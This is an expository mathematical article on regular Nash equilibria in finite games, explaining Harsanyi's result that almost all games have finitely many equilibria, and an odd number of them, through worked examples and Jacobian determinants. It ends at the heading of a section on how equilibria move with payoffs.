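# Regular Nash equilibria in finite games: why almost all games have finitely many equilibria, and an odd number of them

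## Finite games, their equilibria, and the question of how many there are

Game theory is the study of situations in which several people each make a choice and the outcome for each depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof does not establish how many more there may be. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*, proved that the number is finite and odd in almost all such games. This result relies on a property of individual equilibria called regularity. Roughly, the equations that describe a regular equilibrium determine it so firmly that a small change in the payoffs moves it only slightly.

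### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a finite set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. The players choose independently, and each wants a high payoff. For example, two players might each choose A or B, with each getting 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

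| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This coordination example will come back often.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single option. A list of strategies, one for each player, is a profile. Because the players randomise independently, the probability of any combination of pure strategies is a product, and player $i$'s expected payoff from the profile $p$ is

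$$U_i(p) = \sum_{a} \Big( \prod_{j} p_j(a_j) \Big)\, u_i(a).$$

Here the sum runs over all combinations $a$ of pure strategies, $p_j(a_j)$ is the probability that player $j$ plays $a_j$, the $j$-th entry of $a$, and $u_i(a)$ is player $i$'s payoff from $a$. In the coordination example, if player 1 plays A with probability $x$ and player 2 plays A with probability $y$, each player's expected payoff is $2xy + (1-x)(1-y)$. This is linear in each player's own probability when the other's is held fixed.

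A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available against the strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so it reaches the maximum only if every pure strategy with positive weight does. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability. A mixed strategy is therefore a best reply exactly when every pure strategy in its support is one, which von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, calls the best response condition. Checking it takes only finitely many comparisons, even though there are infinitely many mixed strategies. The condition lets us write the definition of equilibrium as equations (the pure strategies in a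 player's support all earn the same payoff) and inequalities (no pure strategy outside the support earns more).

In the coordination example, player 1 expects $2y$ from A and $1-y$ from B. A is better if $y$ exceeds 1/3, and B is better if $y$ is below 1/3. At $y = 1/3$ both give 2/3, so player 1 may mix in any way. Player 2 faces the same comparison with $x$ in place of $y$. The game therefore has three equilibria: both play A, both play B, or each plays A with probability 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the *other* player's payoffs, because they must keep the other player indifferent between A and B. As a result, both play A less often than B, even though coordinating on A gives them a higher payoff.

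A count of equilibria must include mixed ones, which are easy to overlook. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2026) opens with two friends who want to spend a trip together, either camping (worth 3 to each) or at an amusement park (worth 5 to each). The example has two equilibria because the friends can use only pure strategies. If they can also use mixed strategies, there is a third equilibrium, in which each friend chooses camping with probability 5/8.

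### Strict, quasi-strict and completely mixed equilibria

When both players choose A in the coordination example, a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 2 to 0. An equilibrium is strict if, as here, each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others. Strict equilibria are always pure, since a player who mixes in equilibrium gets the same payoff from every option in the mix. Some games have no strict equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The loser could always have won by choosing the other face, so no equilibrium is pure. In the only equilibrium, both players play heads with probability 1/2.

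A profile is completely mixed if each player plays each of their pure strategies with positive probability. The equilibrium of matching pennies is completely mixed, and so is the one with probability 1/3 in the coordination example.

Larger games have many profiles that are neither pure nor completely mixed. von Stengel gives an example in which player 1 chooses among three rows and player 2 between two columns. Player 1's payoffs are (3, 3) in the top row, (2, 5) in the middle row and (0, 6) in the bottom row; player 2's are (3, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). In one equilibrium, player 1 plays the middle row with probability 3/5 and the bottom row with probability 2/5, while player 2 plays the columns with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4 from either the middle or the bottom row, but only 3 from the top row. Player 2's expected payoff is 12/5 from either column.

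That equilibrium is not strict, because player 1 could shift weight between the middle and bottom rows at no cost. But the unused top row is strictly worse than the rows in use. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every pure best reply is in the support, so that no player has an unused option that would do equally well. Strict equilibria satisfy this condition, and completely mixed ones satisfy it trivially, having no unused options. (Harsanyi's own words for support, strict and quasi-strict are "carrier", "strong" and "quasi-strong".)

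### Three equilibria, two, or infinitely many

Changing one cell of the coordination example and scaling another gives a one-cell game, in which both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Player 1 expects $y$ from A and 0 from B. If player 2 ever plays A, player 1's only best reply is A, and the same holds with the players exchanged, so both playing A is a strict equilibrium. If player 2 never plays A, player 1 gets 0 either way, so both playing B is also an equilibrium. There are no others, because if one player puts any weight on A, the other must play A for certain, and then so must the first. The one-cell game therefore has exactly two equilibria. The one at B is not quasi-strict, because A is an unused best reply for both players. Nash's 1951 paper includes this game among its illustrations and describes the equilibrium at B as "an example of instability".

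If we also change the last remaining 1 to 0, every strategy is always a best reply, so every profile is an equilibrium and there are infinitely many. This can happen even when the payoffs are not all equal. In another of Nash's illustrations, each player's payoff is 1 or 0 depending only on what the other player does. Neither player can influence their own payoff, so every profile is again an equilibrium.

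Nash gave six such illustrations, all with two players and two pure strategies each. They have one, one, three, infinitely many, three and two equilibria, respectively. The games with two and with infinitely many equilibria have ties, meaning that against some pure strategy of the opponent, a player gets the same payoff from both of their own pure strategies. Would a slight change in the payoffs remove these cases, or do some games keep two equilibria, or a whole continuum, under every small change?

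### What "almost all games" means

To define "special", we can treat games of a given size as points in a space. Once the number of players and the number of pure strategies for each are fixed, a game is just a list of payoffs. A 2×2 game has four cells with two payoffs in each, so it is a list of eight numbers, or a point in eight-dimensional Euclidean space. Read row by row, the coordination example is (2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), the one-cell game is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the game with all payoffs zero is the origin. In general, $n$ players with $K_1, \dots, K_n$ pure strategies have $K = K_1 \times \cdots \times K_n$ strategy combinations, so the space of games has $nK$ dimensions. For three players with two pure strategies each, it has 24 dimensions.

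A set of points in such a space has measure zero if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. A line in the plane has measure zero, and so does a plane in three-dimensional space. The 2×2 games in which two particular payoffs are equal form a seven-dimensional slice of the eight-dimensional space, and this slice also has measure zero. Eight payoffs drawn at random from a distribution with a density lie in this slice with probability zero.

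Measure zero alone is too weak a notion of "negligible". The games whose payoffs are all rational numbers form a set of measure zero, yet there is one arbitrarily close to any game. If the exceptional games were scattered in this way, an analyst who knew the payoffs to ten decimal places could never rule out that the game was exceptional. The exceptional set must therefore also be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Any game outside a closed set has a neighbourhood outside it too, so sufficiently small errors in the payoffs cannot move the game into the exceptional set. "Almost all games" thus means all games of a given size except those in a closed set of measure zero. Harsanyi took the closure requirement from the economist Gerard Debreu, who had used it in a similar problem about markets three years earlier.

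For 2×2 games, we can count the equilibria by hand using only this definition. Let $g_A$ be player 1's gain from playing A instead of B when player 2 plays A, and $g_B$ the same gain when player 2 plays B. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be player 2's gains from playing A instead of B when player 1 plays A and B, respectively. Suppose none of these four numbers is zero.

- If $g_A$ and $g_B$ have the same sign, one of player 1's pure strategies is better whatever player 2 does. Player 2 has a single best reply to it, and the game has one equilibrium. The same argument works with the players exchanged.
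- If $g_A$ and $g_B$ have opposite signs, and so do $h_A$ and $h_B$, each player can make the other indifferent with exactly one probability strictly between 0 and 1. That gives one completely mixed equilibrium. If both players want to match, or both want to mismatch, there are two pure equilibria besides, which makes three. If one wants to match and the other to mismatch, as in matching pennies, there are none besides, which leaves one.

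A profile in which only one player mixes cannot be an equilibrium here, since that player's two strategies would have to tie against the other player's pure strategy. So a 2×2 game without such ties has one equilibrium or three. Every 2×2 game with two equilibria or infinitely many satisfies at least one of the equations $g_A = 0$, $g_B = 0$, $h_A = 0$ and $h_B = 0$. Each equation defines a seven-dimensional slice of the space of games, and the union of the four slices is a closed set of measure zero. The one-cell game lies on two of the slices, and the game with all payoffs zero lies on all four.

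Listing cases soon becomes impractical in larger games. With two players, the equations for a given pair of supports are linear, but with three or more, as von Stengel points out, the equations contain products of different players' probabilities. The solutions of such polynomial equations are much harder to count.

### From existence to counting

Nash's proof of 1950 used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and his 1951 paper replaced it with a proof from Brouwer's. Both proofs show that an equilibrium exists, but not how many there are. The first general count came from Lemke and Howson (1964), who gave a constructive proof of existence for bimatrix games, which are finite games with two players, in *Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*. They found that the number of equilibria is finite and odd in the nondegenerate case. (A bimatrix game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure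 best replies than it has pure strategies in its support.) Economists faced a similar question about how many price systems make supply equal demand. In *Economies with a Finite Set of Equilibria*, Debreu (1970) observed that theorists could prove uniqueness only under strong assumptions, and showed instead that every economy outside a closed set of measure zero has finitely many equilibria. In 1971, independently of the work on markets, Robert Wilson and Joachim Rosenmüller, the latter in *On a Generalization of the Lemke–Howson Algorithm to Noncooperative N-Person Games*, extended the Lemke–Howson method and the odd count to games with any finite number of players. Harsanyi's 1973 paper gave a new proof of Wilson's theorem. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that Harsanyi's treatment of exceptional games follows the approach Debreu had introduced for economies.

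Research on economies continued for another half century. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (Castro and Gothen, 2025) extends the finiteness result to an open and dense set of economies with prices ranging over all positive values. It does the same within the class of critical economies, to which the classical argument does not apply.

Harsanyi proved that almost all finite games are regular, meaning that the matrix of derivatives of the equilibrium equations has a non-zero determinant at every equilibrium. He also proved that almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria. Game theorists use both theorems as standard tools, usually writing "generic" for "almost all". For example, *Extreme Equilibria* (2026), a paper on what players can gain from correlating their choices, relies on Harsanyi's result that a generic game has finitely many equilibria,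 all of them regular.

An odd number cannot be zero, so the oddness result also implies that almost every game has an equilibrium. The exceptional games do too. They lie in a closed set of measure zero, which contains no box, however small, so each is the limit of a sequence of games outside the set. If we take one equilibrium from each game in the sequence, some subsequence of these equilibria converges, because the strategy profiles lie in a closed and bounded space. Expected payoffs vary continuously with payoffs and probabilities, so the limit is an equilibrium of the exceptional game. The exceptional game need not have an odd number of equilibria, however, because two equilibria can merge in the limit, or a new one can appear there, as happens in the one-cell game.

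## When a Nash equilibrium is regular

The best response condition gives a different list of equations and inequalities for each combination of supports. To define regularity, we need a single system that covers every combination and has as many equations as unknowns.

### The equilibrium equations

Write $U_i(k, p_{-i})$ for the payoff that player $i$ expects from the pure strategy $k$ when the others play as in the profile $p$. The system consists of one equation for every player $i$ and every pure strategy $k$ of that player:

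$$p_i(k)\,\big[\,U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(p)\,\big] = 0.$$

The product is zero if the player never uses $k$, or if $k$ earns exactly the player's expected payoff. The best response condition ensures that at least one of these holds in equilibrium, so every equilibrium solves the system.

Some profiles that are not equilibria also solve the system, because it leaves out the inequalities. In a pure profile, each player's chosen strategy earns the player's expected payoff, and all the other strategies have probability zero, so every pure profile is a solution. In general, the solutions are the profiles in which each player is indifferent among the strategies in their support. Such a profile would be an equilibrium if we deleted all the unused strategies from the game. In the full game, it is an equilibrium only if no unused strategy earns more. The extra solutions don't matter here, as van Damme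 remarks, because we will examine the equations only at profiles that we already know to be equilibria.

The system has one redundant equation for each player. The left-hand sides of player $i$'s equations add up to $U_i(p) - U_i(p) = 0$ at every profile, so if all but one of them are zero, the last is zero as well. Each player also has one redundant unknown, since the player's probabilities sum to 1. We can therefore pick one pure strategy for each player, drop its equation, and replace its probability with 1 minus the sum of that player's other probabilities. That leaves $m = \sum_i (K_i - 1)$ equations in $m$ free probabilities, where $K_i$ is the number of player $i$'s pure strategies.

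In the coordination example, $m$ is 2. Let $x$ and $y$ again be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 play A, and drop the equations for B. Player 1 gets $2y$ from A and $2xy + (1-x)(1-y)$ overall, and the difference is $(1-x)(3y-1)$. By symmetry, the two equations are

$$f_1 = x(1-x)(3y-1) = 0, \qquad f_2 = y(1-y)(3x-1) = 0.$$

They have five solutions: the four pure profiles and the point $x = y = 1/3$. Three of these are the equilibria we already know, and the other two are the profiles in which one player chooses A and the other B.

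### The Jacobian and the definition

Consider a solution of one equation $f(x) = 0$ in one unknown. If the slope of $f$ there is not zero, the graph crosses the axis at that point and $f$ has no other zero close by. If the slope is zero, the graph may cross the axis, touch it without crossing, or run along it.

With $m$ functions of $m$ variables, the Jacobian $J$ takes the place of the slope. It is the $m \times m$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the partial derivative of the $i$-th function with respect to the $j$-th variable, the rate at which that function changes when only that variable moves. If we take a small step $h$ away from a solution, the functions change from zero to approximately $Jh$.

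The determinant of a square matrix $J$ is a number whose absolute value is the factor by which $J$ scales areas, or volumes in higher dimensions. For a 2×2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, it is $ad - bc$. The determinant is zero exactly when $J$ flattens some direction, meaning that $Jh = 0$ for some nonzero step $h$. Such a matrix is called singular.

An equilibrium is **regular** if the Jacobian of the equilibrium equations has a non-zero determinant there, and **irregular** otherwise. Any small step away from a regular equilibrium violates at least one equation by an amount roughly proportional to the step, so no other equilibrium lies close to it. At an irregular equilibrium, all the equations still hold to a first approximation along at least one direction.

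The definition does not depend on which strategies we dropped. For each player, the changes in probability must sum to zero, and so must the resulting changes in the left-hand sides of the equations. The Jacobian therefore represents a linear map from the space of changes that sum to zero for each player to itself. Dropping a different strategy changes only the coordinates used to describe this map, which does not affect its determinant.

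### Four equilibria worked out

The Jacobian of the coordination example is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} (1-2x)(3y-1) & 3x(1-x) \\ 3y(1-y) & (1-2y)(3x-1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Equilibrium | First row | Second row | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A ($x = y = 1$) | −2, 0 | 0, −2 | 4 |
| Both play B ($x = y = 0$) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 1 |
| Mixed ($x = y = 1/3$) | 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0 | −4/9 |

No determinant is zero, so all three equilibria are regular, and so is the game. Regularity doesn't depend on the determinant's sign, but the sign will matter when we count equilibria. At the two pure equilibria, the diagonal entries give the loss to a player who switches actions while the other player doesn't. That loss is 2 for switching away from A and 1 for switching away from B.

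In the one-cell game, where both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, the same calculation gives $f_1 = x(1-x)y$ and $f_2 = xy(1-y)$. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} (1-2x)y & x(1-x) \\ y(1-y) & x(1-2y) \end{pmatrix}.$$

When both players choose A, the matrix has −1 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 and the equilibrium is regular. When both choose B, every entry is zero, so the determinant is 0 and the equilibrium is irregular, which makes the game irregular too.

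We can see the difference by moving slightly away from B. Suppose each player puts probability 0.01 on A. In the coordination example, $f_1$ moves from 0 to about −0.0096, roughly as far as the probabilities moved. In the one-cell game, it moves to about 0.0001. The equation still fails, but only by about the square of the step, and the Jacobian contains only first derivatives, so it does not capture second-order changes.

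### How the determinant factors

In larger games, we rarely need to compute the whole determinant, because at an equilibrium it splits into simple factors. To see this, we choose each player's dropped strategy $r_i$ from that player's support.

We start with an unused strategy $k$. Its equation has the factor $p_i(k)$, which is zero at the equilibrium, so the derivative with respect to any other probability is also zero. The derivative with respect to $p_i(k)$ is $U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(p)$, the payoff gap of $k$, which is the amount player $i$ would gain by switching to $k$. The row for $k$ therefore has the payoff gap on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Expanding the determinant along this row factors out the gap and removes the row and column of $k$. We do the same for every unused strategy.

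The remaining rows belong to strategies in the supports. Here the bracket is zero at the equilibrium, so the derivative of the product is $p_i(k)$ times the derivative of the bracket, and we can pull out $p_i(k)$. To simplify the bracket, let $D_i(k) = U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(r_i, p_{-i})$ be the advantage of $k$ over the dropped strategy. Then

$$U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(p) = D_i(k) - \sum_{l \neq r_i} p_i(l)\, D_i(l).$$

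Within the support, every $D_i(l)$ is zero at the equilibrium, so each row is the derivative of $D_i(k)$ minus one and the same weighted sum of such derivatives. Subtracting that sum from all of player $i$'s rows multiplies the determinant by 1 minus the sum of the weights, which is $p_i(r_i)$. Altogether,

$$\det J = \prod_{\text{unused } k} \big[U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(p)\big] \;\times \prod_{\text{used } k} p_i(k) \;\times\; \det M.$$

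The products run over the strategies of all players. $M$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the indifference equations $D_i(k) = 0$, with one equation and one variable for each strategy in the supports except the dropped ones. If the equilibrium is pure, there are no indifference equations, and $\det M = 1$ by convention. In *Regular Potential Games*, Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) make the same separation for a closely related set of equations. Their Jacobian has one block for the indifference equations and a diagonal block for the payoff gaps, with zeros below the first block.

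The middle factor is never zero, because used strategies have positive probability. Regularity therefore depends only on the other two factors. This immediately implies two of the relations between regularity and the types of equilibrium introduced earlier.

- *Every strict equilibrium is regular.* Each player uses one pure strategy, and every other strategy has a negative gap. The determinant is a product of negative numbers, so it cannot be zero.
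- *Every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict.* If an unused strategy were also a best reply, its gap would be zero, and so would the whole determinant.

Van Damme reaches the same conclusions through eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors whose direction it does not turn. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and the payoff gap of each unused strategy is an eigenvalue. At a strict equilibrium, all $m$ eigenvalues are payoff gaps.

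We can apply the formula to von Stengel's example with three rows and two columns. In the equilibrium described earlier, the lower two rows have probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, and the columns have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The product of these four probabilities is 4/75. The unused top row gives a payoff of 3 instead of 4, a gap of −1. Let $z$ be the probability of the bottom row and $w$ that of the second column. The advantage of the bottom row over the middle one is $3w - 2$, and the advantage of the second column over the first is $2 - 5z$. The coefficients of $z$ and $w$ form the matrix $M$, with rows $(0, 3)$ and $(-5, 0)$ and determinant 15. The full determinant is $-1 \times 4/75 \times 15 = -4/5$, which is nonzero, so the equilibrium is regular.

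### Who can mix in a regular equilibrium

The zeros on the diagonal of $M$ in this example are no accident. Whether a player is indifferent depends only on what the others do, so the derivatives of player $i$'s indifference equations with respect to player $i$'s own probabilities are all zero. If player $i$ has $s_i$ strategies in the support, then $s_i - 1$ rows of $M$ have non-zero entries only in the columns of the other players. If there are fewer such columns than rows, the rows are linearly dependent and $\det M$ is zero. Every regular equilibrium therefore satisfies

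$$s_i - 1 \;\le\; \sum_{j \neq i} (s_j - 1) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The other players must together have enough free probabilities to keep player $i$ indifferent, so a regular equilibrium never has exactly one player mixing.

With three or more players, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the entries of $M$ depend on the equilibrium as well as on the payoffs. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and each gets 2 if all choose A, 1 if all choose B, and 0 otherwise. If the other two play A with probabilities $y$ and $z$, the advantage of A over B is $2yz - (1-y)(1-z) = yz + y + z - 1$. If all three play A with the same probability, this advantage is zero when that probability is $\sqrt{2} - 1$, about 0.41. The derivative with respect to $y$ is $z + 1$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ at the equilibrium. $M$ then has zeros on the diagonal and $\sqrt{2}$ everywhere else, so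 its determinant is $4\sqrt{2}$. This is nonzero, so the equilibrium is regular, but we had to find the equilibrium before we could evaluate $M$.

### A test for two-player games

In a bimatrix game, each player faces only one opponent, so the indifference equations are linear and the entries of $M$ are constants. By the inequality above, neither player can have more free probabilities than the other, so the two supports must have the same size. If they do, $M$ consists of two square blocks, one with player 1's payoffs and one with player 2's, and $\det M$ is, up to sign, the product of their determinants.

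Each block has a simpler description in terms of the payoffs themselves. Let $A_S$ be the table of player 1's payoffs, restricted to the rows and columns in the supports. Border it with a column of −1s on the right, a row of 1s below, and a 0 in the corner:

$$\bar{A}_S = \begin{pmatrix} A_S & -\mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{1}^{\top} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we subtract the dropped row from the other payoff rows, and the dropped column from the other payoff columns, this matrix becomes player 1's block of $M$ with a trivial border, so the two have the same determinant. The bordered matrix is also the coefficient matrix of the system requiring that every row in the support give player 1 the same payoff $v$ against player 2's strategy, and that player 2's probabilities add up to 1. If this matrix is non-singular, the system determines player 2's probabilities and $v$ uniquely.

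An equilibrium of a bimatrix game is regular exactly when it is quasi-strict, its two supports have the same size, and the bordered matrices of both players' payoffs on the supports are non-singular, so one can test for regularity without calculus.

The border is needed because the determinant of a plain payoff table can be zero at a regular equilibrium, and it can change when the strategic situation does not. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, player 1's table has rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and its determinant is zero. The bordered matrices have determinants 4 for player 1 and −4 for player 2, and the equilibrium is regular. Adding 2 to all of player 1's payoffs leaves the game strategically the same but changes the determinant of the plain table to 8. The bordered determinant is still 4.

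The plain table does work if all payoffs are positive, because its determinant equals the bordered one multiplied by the player's equilibrium payoff. Mathijs Jansen uses this version in his chapter of *Surveys in game theory and related topics*, edited by Peters and Vrieze (1987). For games with positive payoffs, he shows that a quasi-strict equilibrium is isolated exactly when its supports have equal size and the payoff tables on those supports are non-singular, and that in bimatrix games the isolated quasi-strict equilibria are the regular ones. Requiring positive payoffs loses no generality, since we can add a constant to a player's payoffs without changing the equilibria.

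In an example from Swenson and colleagues, equilibria fail to be regular in two ways. Both players get 0 if player 1 chooses the top row. If player 1 chooses the bottom row, both get 1 in the left column and −1 in the right one. The bottom row with the left column is a strict equilibrium, hence regular. If player 1 plays the top row, player 2 is indifferent, and player 1 can't gain by switching as long as player 2 plays left with a probability of at most 1/2, so these are equilibria too. When that probability is strictly between 0 and 1/2, the equilibrium is quasi-strict but irregular, because player 1 uses one strategy and player 2 uses two, so their supports differ in size. At exactly 1/2, the bottom row becomes an unused best reply, so the equilibrium is not even quasi-strict.

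The third way an equilibrium can fail to be regular occurs in the 2×2 game with all payoffs zero. If both players mix, the equilibrium is quasi-strict and the supports have the same size, but the bordered matrices are singular.

The test also connects regularity with Lemke and Howson's nondegeneracy condition, which requires that no mixed strategy have more pure best replies than pure strategies in its support. Van Damme notes that this condition makes every equilibrium regular. In equilibrium, the strategies in player 1's support are all best replies to player 2's strategy, so player 1's support cannot be larger than player 2's. The reverse also holds, so the supports are the same size and neither player has an unused best reply. If player 1's bordered matrix were singular, we could shift player 2's probabilities along a line while keeping the strategies in player 1's support tied. Eventually,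 either one of those probabilities would reach zero or another of player 1's strategies would join the tie. In both cases, player 1 would have more best replies than player 2 had strategies in use, which violates nondegeneracy. The argument for player 2's matrix is the same.

A regular game can still be degenerate. Suppose each player chooses A or B. Player 2 always does better with A, while player 1 prefers A if player 2 chooses A and is indifferent if player 2 chooses B. The only equilibrium is for both to play A. It is strict, so the game is regular. But player 1 has two best replies to the pure strategy B, so the game is degenerate. Unlike nondegeneracy, which restricts payoffs throughout the game, regularity restricts them only at the equilibria.

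### Harsanyi's reference strategy

Harsanyi used slightly different equations in 1973. He numbered each player's pure strategies and compared all the others with number 1:

$$p_i(1)\,p_i(k)\,\big[\,U_i(k, p_{-i}) - U_i(1, p_{-i})\,\big] = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, K_i.$$

Together with the requirement that each player's probabilities add up to 1, these equations also hold at every equilibrium and at every pure profile. He called an equilibrium regular if their Jacobian has a non-zero determinant there. The equations are identical to the ones above when each player has two strategies. With three or more, an equilibrium can be regular under one set of equations but not the other if strategy 1 is not in the support.

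Adding a third option, C, for player 1 to the coordination example shows this. C always yields −1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, so player 1 would never choose it and the three equilibria are unchanged. When both play B, the equilibrium is strict: player 1 would lose 1 by switching to A and 2 by switching to C, and player 2 would lose 1 by switching to A. The factorisation gives the determinant $(-1)(-2)(-1) = -2$. If A is the reference strategy in Harsanyi's equations, player 1's equation for C has the factor $p_1(A)\,p_1(C)$. Both probabilities are zero at this equilibrium, so every derivative of the equation is zero. The Jacobian therefore has a row of zeros, and its determinant is zero. This makes the strict equilibrium irregular when A is the reference strategy, although it is regular when B is.

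The same calculation as for the factorisation shows how the two determinants are related at any equilibrium:

$$\det J_{\text{Harsanyi}} = \det J \times \prod_i p_i(1)^{K_i - 2}.$$

(Here $p_i(1)^0$ is taken to be 1.) If every reference strategy is in the support, the extra factor is positive, so the two determinants are either both zero or both nonzero. If a player with three or more strategies has a reference strategy outside the support, Harsanyi's determinant is always zero. In von Stengel's example, it is −12/25 with the middle row as the reference, −8/25 with the bottom row, and 0 with the top row.

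In his proofs, Harsanyi treats the numbering of the strategies as arbitrary and renumbers them so that number 1 is in the support of the equilibrium he is considering, but his definition omits this condition. With a fixed numbering, the definition would contradict his main theorem. A small change in the payoffs of the game with option C leaves the equilibrium at B strict, and Harsanyi's determinant there remains zero. All games in a neighbourhood of this one would then be irregular, and a neighbourhood does not have measure zero.

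The definition avoids this problem if it requires each player's reference strategy to be in the support. Swenson and colleagues credit the now standard wording to van Damme's *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form* (1981), which reorders each player's strategies to meet this condition and then requires a non-zero determinant. Van Damme also proved that the choice of reference strategy within the support does not affect whether an equilibrium is regular. This follows from the formula above, because a different choice multiplies the determinant by a positive number.

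The equations used in this section avoid the problem because they compare each strategy's payoff with the player's expected payoff, so they need no reference strategy. Van Damme's 2002 survey takes them from Ritzberger (1994), *The Theory of Normal Form Games from the Differentiable Viewpoint*. An earlier paper by Ritzberger and Vogelsberger (1990), *The Nash Field*, had already started from a modified definition of regularity. If we read each left-hand side as the rate at which a strategy's probability changes, a strategy gains probability when it earns more than the player's average and loses probability when it earns less. These rates attach an arrow to every profile. The arrows form the field in the 1990 paper's title, and the solutions of the equations are the profiles where the arrow has length zero.

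Jansen also objected that some solutions of Harsanyi's and van Damme's equations are not equilibria, and that some equilibria are not solutions. The second objection does not apply to Harsanyi's equations as printed, since the product is zero at every equilibrium. For bimatrix games with positive payoffs, Jansen proposed a system without a reference strategy. He divides each player's probabilities by the *other* player's expected payoff. Every strategy in use then earns exactly 1, and the equations require that each scaled probability, multiplied by 1 minus the payoff of its strategy, is zero. The scaled probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so no equation has to be dropped. If we also require that no strategy earns more than 1 and no scaled probability is negative, the only solutions are the equilibria and the point where everything is zero. *Regular equilibrium points of bimatrix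 games* (1987) proves that this definition of regularity is equivalent to the original one.

In 1993, Faruk Gul, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti gave another variant, using a map from mixed profiles to mixed profiles whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria. They call an equilibrium regular if it is quasi-strict and the identity matrix minus the map's matrix of derivatives has a non-zero determinant there. Their definition explicitly requires quasi-strictness, which the definition based on the equilibrium equations implies.

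## Why a regular equilibrium is isolated, and why an isolated one need not be regular

A regular equilibrium is isolated, meaning that some neighbourhood of it contains no other equilibrium. To prove this, we need a bound on the higher-order terms that the Jacobian leaves out.

### No second equilibrium close by

Let $p^*$ be a regular equilibrium, written as a list of the $m$ free probabilities, and let $f$ be the list of the left-hand sides of the $m$ equations. These are polynomials that vanish at $p^*$, so after a step $h$ we have

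$$f(p^* + h) = Jh + r(h),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian at $p^*$ and $r(h)$ contains only terms of second and higher order. For steps of length at most 1, there is a positive constant $C$ such that $|r(h)| \le C|h|^2$. Because $J$ is non-singular, $Jh$ is nonzero for every step of length 1. These steps form a closed and bounded set, so $|Jh|$ has a smallest value $c$ on it, and $c$ is positive. It follows that $|Jh| \ge c|h|$ for steps of any length, and therefore

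$$|f(p^* + h)| \;\ge\; c|h| - C|h|^2 \;=\; |h|\,(c - C|h|).$$

The right-hand side is positive for every nonzero step shorter than both 1 and $c/C$, so the equations have no other solution within that distance. Any equilibrium that close to $p^*$ solves the equations, even if it uses strategies outside the support of $p^*$, because the equations are the same for all supports. So $p^*$ is the only equilibrium within that distance and is therefore isolated.

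At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination example, we can see the linear term winning. Write $x = 1/3 + s$ and $y = 1/3 + t$. The first equation becomes

$$f_1 = t\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + s - 3s^2\right) = 0.$$

For small $s$ the bracket is close to 2/3, so $t$ must be zero. The bracket is zero only at $s = -1/3$ and $s = 2/3$, where player 1 stops mixing. By symmetry, the second equation gives $s = 0$ unless player 2 stops mixing.

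The inverse function theorem gives slightly more than we need. The map $f$ is one-to-one close to $p^*$, so no two profiles there produce the same list of values, whether or not those values are zero. Swenson and colleagues compare regular equilibria with the non-degenerate critical points of a function, the points where the first derivatives vanish and the matrix of second derivatives is non-singular. In the coordination example, both players have the same expected payoff, $3xy - x - y + 1$. Its only critical point is $x = y = 1/3$, and its matrix of second derivatives has rows (0, 3) and (3, 0), with determinant −9. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a non-degenerate saddle point of the common payoff.

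A regular game has finitely many equilibria because each one is isolated. If it had infinitely many, some sequence of distinct equilibria would converge, since the set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded. The limit $q$ would also be an equilibrium. Every neighbourhood of $q$ would contain other equilibria, so $q$ would not be isolated and could not be regular.

Harsanyi's proof of finiteness is longer. He showed that each equilibrium of a regular, quasi-strict game is an endpoint of a branch of an algebraic curve, and that the curve has finitely many branches with at most two such endpoints each. His argument also leads to the odd count, which compactness alone does not. The compactness argument requires only that the equilibria be isolated, so it also covers irregular games whose equilibria are all isolated. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that the equilibria of any finite game form finitely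 many connected pieces, a theorem van Damme includes in his survey. Therefore, if a game has infinitely many equilibria, some of them form a continuum.

### How a regular equilibrium moves with the payoffs

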